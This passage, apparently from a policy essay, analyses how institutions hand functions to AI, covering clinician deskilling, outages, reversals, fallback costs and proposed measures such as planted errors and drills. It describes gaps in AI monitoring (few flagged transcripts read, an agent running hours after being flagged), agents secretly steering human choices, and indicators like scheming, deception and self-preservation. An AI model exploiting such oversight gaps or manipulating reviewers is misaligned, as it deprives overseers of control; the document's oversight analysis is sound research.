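Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. If that is right, a handover could remain reversible for ten or fifteen years, then become irreversible as the last experienced people retire. The system's daily performance would not show the change. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of operators and of attention, and did not measure how fast skills faded in any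 plant.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known measurement for AI comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI from about three months afterwards.

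The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool, they found one in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance.

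Someone who looked only at the later months would have concluded that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. A bank or benefits office could make the same mistake by comparing its AI system with staff who had depended on it for a year.

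The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which Zhou notes can strongly affect what they find. Detection also fell most at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, as it would if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

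A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested something closer to a reversal. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

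| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they got it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided results fell, so the loss of skill may be real but temporary.

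That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reverse a handover, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Other evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

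In both countries, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. They examined the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI highlighted things they might have missed. But a referee whose office has handed over appeals to AI may not write a ruling for years, and neither study indicates how much of the referee's skill would come back, or how soon.

### A day without Microsoft

Institutions can also lose a system without choosing to switch it off. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on November 12, 2026, and stayed down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the company's preliminary review, reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reports that a routine upgrade set off a chain of server failures that disrupted hospitals, courts,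 airlines and businesses in at least 74 countries. The outage also affected police emergency calls and AI tools, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026).

Some companies kept working by telephone, using calls to stay in touch with customers and partners (Kerner, *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, 2026). Other organizations postponed their work. Some British hospitals cancelled appointments, and officials told marshals to suspend the day's evictions (The Straits Times, *Outlook outage*, 2026). Postponing is a bad fallback for urgent operations, though it works well for evictions.

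Phantasialand, a German theme park and resort, had no fallback when an automatic system pumped too much chlorine into a pool and the email that should have warned staff never arrived. *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a German broadcaster's report that 15 guests were injured, four of whom needed hospital treatment. The Microsoft outage only stopped the warning, because Microsoft's software didn't control the chlorine. A siren beside the pool would have cost very little, but the resort would first have had to notice that its safety alarm depended on an email service.

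The telephone worked as a fallback during the outage because people had lost a way of communicating for a day but still knew their jobs. If a supplier's failure took away the AI system that decides a bank's loan applications, employees could telephone one another, but that would help only if one of them could assess a loan. The outage is therefore good evidence of how widely institutions depend on a few suppliers, but it was an easier test than losing an AI system that runs a function would be.

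### Organisations that went back

Several organisations have withdrawn an AI system or reversed the staff cuts that came with one. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI tool in colonoscopies for three months. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 40.1% of patients, compared with 41.8% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the unit didn't keep the tool. Going back was easy because the doctors had never stopped doing the colonoscopies themselves.

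Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, and offered the employees their jobs back. The reversal took about a month, and the bank could still reach the people it wanted to keep.

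The Swedish payments company Klarna partly reversed a handover to AI after about 15 months. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Companies seldom publish what such reversals cost.

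Governments have switched systems off too. Australia ended Robodebt, and the Netherlands stopped using its risk model for childcare benefits. Both governments took years to decide, but stopping was then simple because the systems searched for overpayments. A system that pays benefits is much harder to stop, since people could go hungry without the money.

These cases count against any claim that institutions won't withdraw AI. They are weaker evidence about critical functions, because the quick reversals happened while the staff were still there, and Klarna was hiring for work that a newcomer can learn fairly fast. An electricity company that wanted control-room engineers back ten years after the last one left would have to wait much longer. The premise of lock-in therefore looks weak in the first months after a handover and stronger with each year that nobody practises the work.

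### What a fallback costs

An institution can slow this process by paying for *fallback capacity*, the staff, skills and equipment needed to run a function without the AI system. This capacity can be smaller than what the full workload requires. Suppose 9,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 daily decisions are renewals, which it could approve for a month without checking. The 100 remaining caseworkers can decide 2,500 claims a day, so they could handle the other 1,000 and start on the renewals. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but nobody entitled to money would go without it.

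At $80,000 each, those 100 caseworkers cost $8 million a year, and the office still saves $24 million on the 300 it no longer employs. Keeping the 100 in practice is harder. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. In the benefits office, each caseworker could spend one day a week deciding claims without seeing the AI system's answer. Together they would decide 500 claims a day by hand, or 5% of the total. The office could also compare those decisions with the AI system's to check the system at no extra cost.

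Practice on single cases doesn't show whether the whole office can manage, so the office also needs *manual operation days*, when it switches the AI system off. On such a day the caseworkers would decide 2,500 claims, and the other 7,500 would wait until the AI system came back. That delay is the main drawback, but the office would learn whether passwords still work, whether staff can find the files, and whether the payment system accepts a decision that a person has typed in. The office should vary the exercise, since a drill can rehearse only the failures that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for this reason, and argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators otherwise get so little practice.

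Contracts with several suppliers let the office move its claims to another AI company if one fails or triples its price. The office then needs a second contract, a second set of tests and staff who understand both systems. The Straits Times carried an argument that countries should have backups for digital services, as they do for food and medicine. But two suppliers may depend on the same third company. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's outage. As with the payment companies that shared an AI model, a common dependence removes much of the protection. If each of two suppliers is down one day in 500, and a tenth of those outages come from a cloud company they share, both will be down about once in 5,000 days instead of once in 250,000. Even with two fully independent suppliers, the office still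 relies on AI, so it still needs people who know the work.

A staged rollout keeps the old process running while the new one is tested. The office could give the AI system a quarter of its claims every six months, and keep the caseworkers from each stage for an extra six months in case it had to return to the old process. Keeping 75 caseworkers for six months costs $3 million, so four stages would cost $12 million, or half a year's savings. The extra six months would give most faults time to appear, but not all. A Microsoft executive blamed the November outage on a "latent defect" from an update in July, according to Wilkins, so a customer who had tested the update for three months might have found nothing wrong.

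Whether these costs look reasonable depends on what a failure would cost, and estimates vary widely. Haranas cites one survey in which 57% of operators said their last major outage cost more than $100,000, and another in which high-impact outages cost an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that hourly rate, a 24-hour outage costs about $44 million. A company that spent $8 million a year on a fallback that prevented the whole loss would save money if such an outage happened more than once every five or six years. If an outage cost $100,000, the same fallback would not be worth its cost.

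A company deciding how much fallback capacity to keep will usually count its own losses but not its customers', so it will tend to keep less than the public needs. It also has to compete with companies that keep none. A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring every bank or electricity company to show, in a drill, that it can run its most important functions for a set number of days without AI. Because its competitors would have to meet the same requirement, no company would lose business by keeping the staff it needs for this.

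## What evidence would tell a fast handover from a gradual one

Drills in which banks operate without the AI system would also be evidence in the wider dispute. If banks gave AI more authority every year and still passed their drills, the premise of lock-in would look weak, but it would look strong if they started to fail. Much of the evidence people cite is less useful because it would be likely under either view.

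How far an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is on one view than on the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of it if the handover is fast / chance of it if the handover is gradual)

Here "fast" means fast and poorly overseen, and "gradual" means gradual with working checkpoints. Suppose someone who thinks the two equally likely learns that AI's score on a hard test has doubled. If the doubling had a 95% chance in a fast handover and a 90% chance in a gradual one, their confidence in a fast handover should rise from 50% to 51%. An observation with a 60% chance in a fast handover and a 10% chance in a gradual one would raise it from 50% to 86%.

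### Evidence that fits both views

Benchmark scores measure AI's abilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a gradual handover, also expect those abilities to improve quickly, so high scores would fit either view. Chan and colleagues add that test questions can leak into the data used to train AI, which would inflate the scores. Counts of users don't help much either, because they don't show what the AI is allowed to do without a person's approval.

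When a company that sells AI agents surveys its customers, it hears from people who have already bought AI, and it profits from a high figure. Even a neutral survey relies on what employees say about themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a new tool and that, to protect their reputations, they may play down AI's part in important decisions.

Company announcements often report how much work AI does. Pistillo and colleagues note that Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, so this figure has little room to rise. It could also stay the same whether people kept the power to approve releases or AI took it over entirely. A company would promise to keep people in charge either way, so that promise is equally uninformative. Staff numbers can mislead too. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable just before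 full automation, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it handed over the last tasks.

The absence of disasters so far is also weak evidence. Suppose 100 institutions have each let AI run a critical function for two years, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per institution per year. The chance of no disaster in that time is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If the work were ten times safer, the chance would be 98%. Someone who thought the two risk levels equally likely should therefore raise their confidence in the safer one only from 50% to 54%. A disaster wouldn't by itself settle whether the handover is fast or gradual either. After the Cruise accident, California took back the company's permits, as someone who expects gradual adoption would predict.

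### Eight measures that could separate them

| Measure | Expected in a fast, poorly overseen handover | Expected in gradual adoption with working checkpoints | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential actions taken without approval | Rises quickly, even for actions that nobody can undo | Rises slowly, and mostly for reversible actions | The institution, from its logs, using a regulator's definition |
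| Actions per overseer | Grows whether or not reviewers can cope | Grows only where tests show that reviewers still catch errors | The institution, from logs and staff records |
| How often reviewers overrule the AI | Falls while many errors get through | Falls only as the AI makes fewer errors | The institution, with an outside auditor |
| Share of planted errors caught | Low, or falling as the workload grows | High and steady | An outside auditor or inspector |
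| Time from fault to detection | Often longer than the time before harm is permanent | Usually shorter than that | The institution, reporting to a regulator |
| Time from first deployment to binding rules | Years of wide use before any rule | Rules arrive before wide use | Researchers, from public records |
| Success in drills without the AI | Falls each year, or nobody holds drills | Staff keep essential work going | A regulator |
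| Number of institutions relying on one model | Most of a sector, with no tested alternative | Few, or many with a tested alternative | A regulator, from suppliers' contracts |

The share of actions taken without approval tests the premise about adoption, planted errors test the one about oversight, and drills test the one about lock-in. An institution could hand over a function quickly and still do well on the planted errors and drills, in which case the speed alone would not be cause for alarm.

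The first measure needs a definition of "consequential". The definition could cover any action that might deprive a person of money, health, liberty or an essential service, or that changes how physical equipment runs. The institution should count actions rather than AI systems. It should also report irreversible actions separately, because a large number of harmless ones could hide them in the total.

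The table doesn't count human checkpoints. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that what people can see depends on which stage they review, so someone who approves an agent's plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step. It recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort that takes, and whether the system recovers.

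A high number of AI actions per human overseer doesn't by itself show that oversight is failing. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's figures that people read at most about one transcript in a million. That might be enough if the monitors caught nearly every problem and stopped the worst actions. But if a serious incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to review, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, but nobody outside it knows by how much.

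Institutions should also report how long they take to stop a problem, as well as how long they take to detect it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An institution that reported only the 15-minute detection time would look much better protected than it was.

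### How a low overrule rate can mislead

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 rulings a month for a benefits office. Reviewers overrule 500 of them in January but only 200 in December. The manager concludes that the AI has improved and proposes to drop the review. The same fall could have another cause, as this table shows, assuming that every ruling the reviewers overrule is wrong:

| | January | December, if the AI improved | December, if reviewers became inattentive |
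|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 625 | 250 | 625 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Rulings overruled | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rulings sent out | 125 | 50 | 425 |

The manager sees 200 overruled drafts in both versions of December. Dropping the review might be reasonable in one version, but in the other the office is already sending out more than three times as many wrong rulings as in January.

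To find out which has happened, the office could plant 50 errors among December's drafts. Attentive reviewers would catch about 40 and inattentive ones about 16, a difference too large to be chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs that are easier to measure, such as reviewers spending less time on each case while approving as many as before, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers who know their manager is timing them can inflate their recorded time by leaving files open while they do something else.

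Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. The office should also plant slanted recommendations, since a reviewer who can spot a factual mistake such as a wrong date may still miss them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

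If AI monitors choose which cases people see, the office has to plant errors among all the cases to measure how many it catches. Suppose the monitors flag 80% of the planted errors and reviewers catch half of those. A test of the reviewers alone would show a 50% catch rate, but the office as a whole catches only 40%. Regulators can require tests like this. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose results the examiners know and the laboratory doesn't, or face penalties.

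### What governments and researchers already collect

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must send legislators a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the date of the first as January 1, 2027. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so most researchers will probably have to work from the yearly reports.

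These reports will help people track dangerous failures of the models, but people will learn little from them about the handover. The reporting duty applies to the companies that develop AI, so a benefits office doesn't have to report that its reviewers approve everything. If the number of reported incidents rises, people also can't tell whether there were more failures or better detection unless the developers report how much their systems do.

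The US government comes closer with its yearly inventory of how federal agencies use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the inventory's growth at 69%, apparently because it started from a higher 2024 total. Brookings attributes more than a quarter of the growth to NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected new uses, better reporting and NASA.

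The inventory also has gaps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part. Work on the requirement began in 2020, but the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026, and its officials told GAO they couldn't determine why it took so long.

A bigger problem is that an agency with a fully deployed high-impact use doesn't have to report how many decisions the system makes, how many take effect without approval, how often staff overrule it or how long faults last. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, asks whether the agency tested the system, monitors it, trains the staff who operate it, and has a fail-safe and a way to appeal. The officials who ran Robodebt could truthfully have answered that people had a right to appeal. Even these questions often go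 unanswered. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

The number of reported high-impact uses could also fall while effective control passed to AI, because of how the government defines them. In 2024 it asked for extra information about AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" decisions affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 it asked only about AI that served as the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost the stricter label, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. An office whose staff sign every AI recommendation unread could sincerely say the same, because a person formally makes the decision.

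OMB could fix much of this by adding a few questions to a form that agencies already fill in. For AI companies, Chan and colleagues propose a short survey that staff complete whenever they sign off on a major decision. Companies could report the most sensitive answers to government in confidence, and the government could publish totals for the industry. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies now choose what to disclose and which units to use, and that none has published a test of the people who review what its AI monitors flag. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common standard.

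The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. A scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental failure of control) summarises how often and how seriously they appear. In August, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put that summer's incidents at Level 2, including the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

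All seven indicators describe how models behave, so they leave out what institutions let the models do. In one of the institute's hypothetical examples, which comes close to a handover, an aid agency's AI system learns to deliver supplies quickly by neglecting people who are hard to reach. But Michigan's MiDAS would probably have stayed at Level 0 while it falsely accused thousands of people, because it neither deceived anyone nor exceeded its permissions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of its researchers describes loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". To measure that erosion directly, the institute would need to add indicators such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

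The institute also notes that companies and governments described the summer's incidents in very different levels of detail, and asks what a standard disclosure form should contain. To help tell a fast handover from a gradual one, a form would need to record when the fault began, when people noticed it, when they stopped it, how many actions the AI took in between, and whether anyone had approved those actions.

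### Proposed thresholds

People on both sides could agree now on which measurements would change their minds. The thresholds below are proposals that no study has established. A regulator would pick 50 institutions that run critical functions and measure them at the end of 2029. The measurements would cover only work that people still approved in 2025, to exclude older automation such as the relays and governors in a power grid, which have acted without human approval for decades.

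| Measure | Favours a fast, poorly overseen handover | Favours gradual adoption with working checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-reverse actions | AI takes most of them without approval at 25% or more of institutions | It does so at 10% or fewer |
| Planted errors | At most institutions, people and AI monitors together miss at least half | At most institutions, they catch at least 90% |
| Serious faults | At least a quarter do permanent harm before anyone stops them | 5% or fewer do |
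| Week-long drills without AI | Half or more of the institutions can't keep essential work going | At least 90% can |
| Shared models | Half or more of the institutions with the same function rely on one model and have no tested alternative | A fifth or fewer do |
| Binding rules | None until three years after a tenth of institutions stop requiring approval | In force before a tenth stop requiring it |

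The overrule rate and the number of actions per overseer have no thresholds, because neither means much without the results for planted errors.

No single row should decide the matter, because the danger arises only where AI gains authority and oversight fails in the same institution. Suppose 13 of the 50 institutions have handed over control, and reviewers miss most planted errors at 26 others. Both figures would cross the threshold for a fast handover, but oversight would not have failed at any of the 13. Someone who expects gradual adoption should reconsider if the first two rows point to a fast handover and the institutions that have given AI the most authority are also missing the planted errors. If those institutions also fail their drills, that would support the premise of lock-in.

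Someone who expects a fast handover should reconsider if AI has become reliable enough for the work and most readings still fall in the right-hand column. If AI isn't reliable enough, institutions may simply have declined to use systems that didn't work. The premise that AI can do the work would then have failed, and nobody would have learned how institutions behave when they can hand over control safely and cheaply.

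Results between the two columns should not change either side's view much. The gap between the columns is wide partly because 50 institutions is a small sample. If the true share for the first row were 25%, there would be about a 1% chance of finding 10% or less, and a narrower gap would make such mistakes more common. The regulator also has to choose the institutions itself, because those that volunteer for planted errors and week-long drills probably expect to pass.
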